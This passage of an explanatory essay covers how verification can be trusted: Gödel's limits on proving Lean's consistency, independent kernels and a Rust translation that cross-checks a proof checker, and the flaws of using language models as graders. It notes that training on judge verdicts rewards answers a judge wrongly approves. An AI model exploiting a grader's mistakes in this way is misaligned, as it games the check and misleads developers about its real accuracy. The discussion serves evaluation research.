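The assumption about set theory is different, because better engineering can't remove the need for something like it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore assume something that Lean cannot prove. A proof of Lean's consistency within Lean would be alarming, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. Deductive reasoning looks much like one of Alston's basic sources in this respect. Mathematicians' best evidence that set theory is consistent is empirical, namely that they have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction.

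Con-leche could still go wrong if there were a bug in the compiler, the software that turns its code into a running program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so agreement between con-leche and con-ron is good evidence that neither compiler has corrupted the result. It isn't evidence that the method is right, because con-ron deliberately copies it.

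These checks cover different risks. Nanoda was written separately, so it can expose programming mistakes in the official kernel. But it implements the same logic, and if that logic were inconsistent, even kernels with no programming mistakes would all accept the same false theorem. Con-leche's proof covers the logic as well as the program, and con-ron covers the compiler. In the Kernel Arena, con-leche and con-ron rejected 94 of the 97 invalid proofs and declined to judge the other three.

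### AI models as graders

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers because human grading is slow and expensive. This can go wrong in two closely related ways, shared errors and circularity.

Suppose a judge is right about 800 of 1,000 questions and marks a model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. A weaker model is right about 600 questions, and the judge is also right about 560 of those, so it marks those 560 answers correct. Both are wrong about 160 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the judge marks another 96 answers correct, and the weaker model scores 65.6% instead of 60%.

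Suppose a judge model grades answers to 1,000 questions by comparing them with its own. A stronger model answers 900 correctly. If the judge is right about 780 of those 900, it will wrongly reject the other 120 answers. If the two models also share 48 wrong answers, the stronger model will score 82.8% instead of 90%. A copy of the judge would score 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

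Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer who uses last year's best model to grade this year's may therefore underestimate the improvement.

The circularity is easy to miss when the answer key also comes from a model. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges' scores with one another on three sets of answers. The average correlation was 0.49 on the two sets labeled by people and 0.71 on the one labeled by GPT-4. The paper suggests that the judges had learned standards similar to GPT-4's. If so, how well a judge does on that set partly measures its resemblance to GPT-4. Kohli avoided one newer benchmark because some of its answers came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude.

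The problem gets worse when developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. This rewards a model for whatever the judge approves of, including answers the judge approves by mistake. The judge's approval is then weaker evidence about the trained model, as with any test that becomes a target.

A grader's verdicts are still useful if someone compares a sample of them with answers established in another way. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Suppose nine judges unanimously approve 10,000 answers, and people carefully check a random 300 of these and find 27 wrong. The true error rate is then probably between about 6% and 13%. Further agreement among the judges would not have revealed this.

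Where possible, a second check should be of a different kind from the first. If nine models have already assessed a conclusion, running a program on test cases, looking up the statute or submitting a proof to a proof checker is more informative than asking a tenth model, because these checks are much less likely to share the models' misconceptions. An essay or a piece of advice may have no such check, so developers have to rely on people, who share some errors with each other and with the models that learned from their writing.
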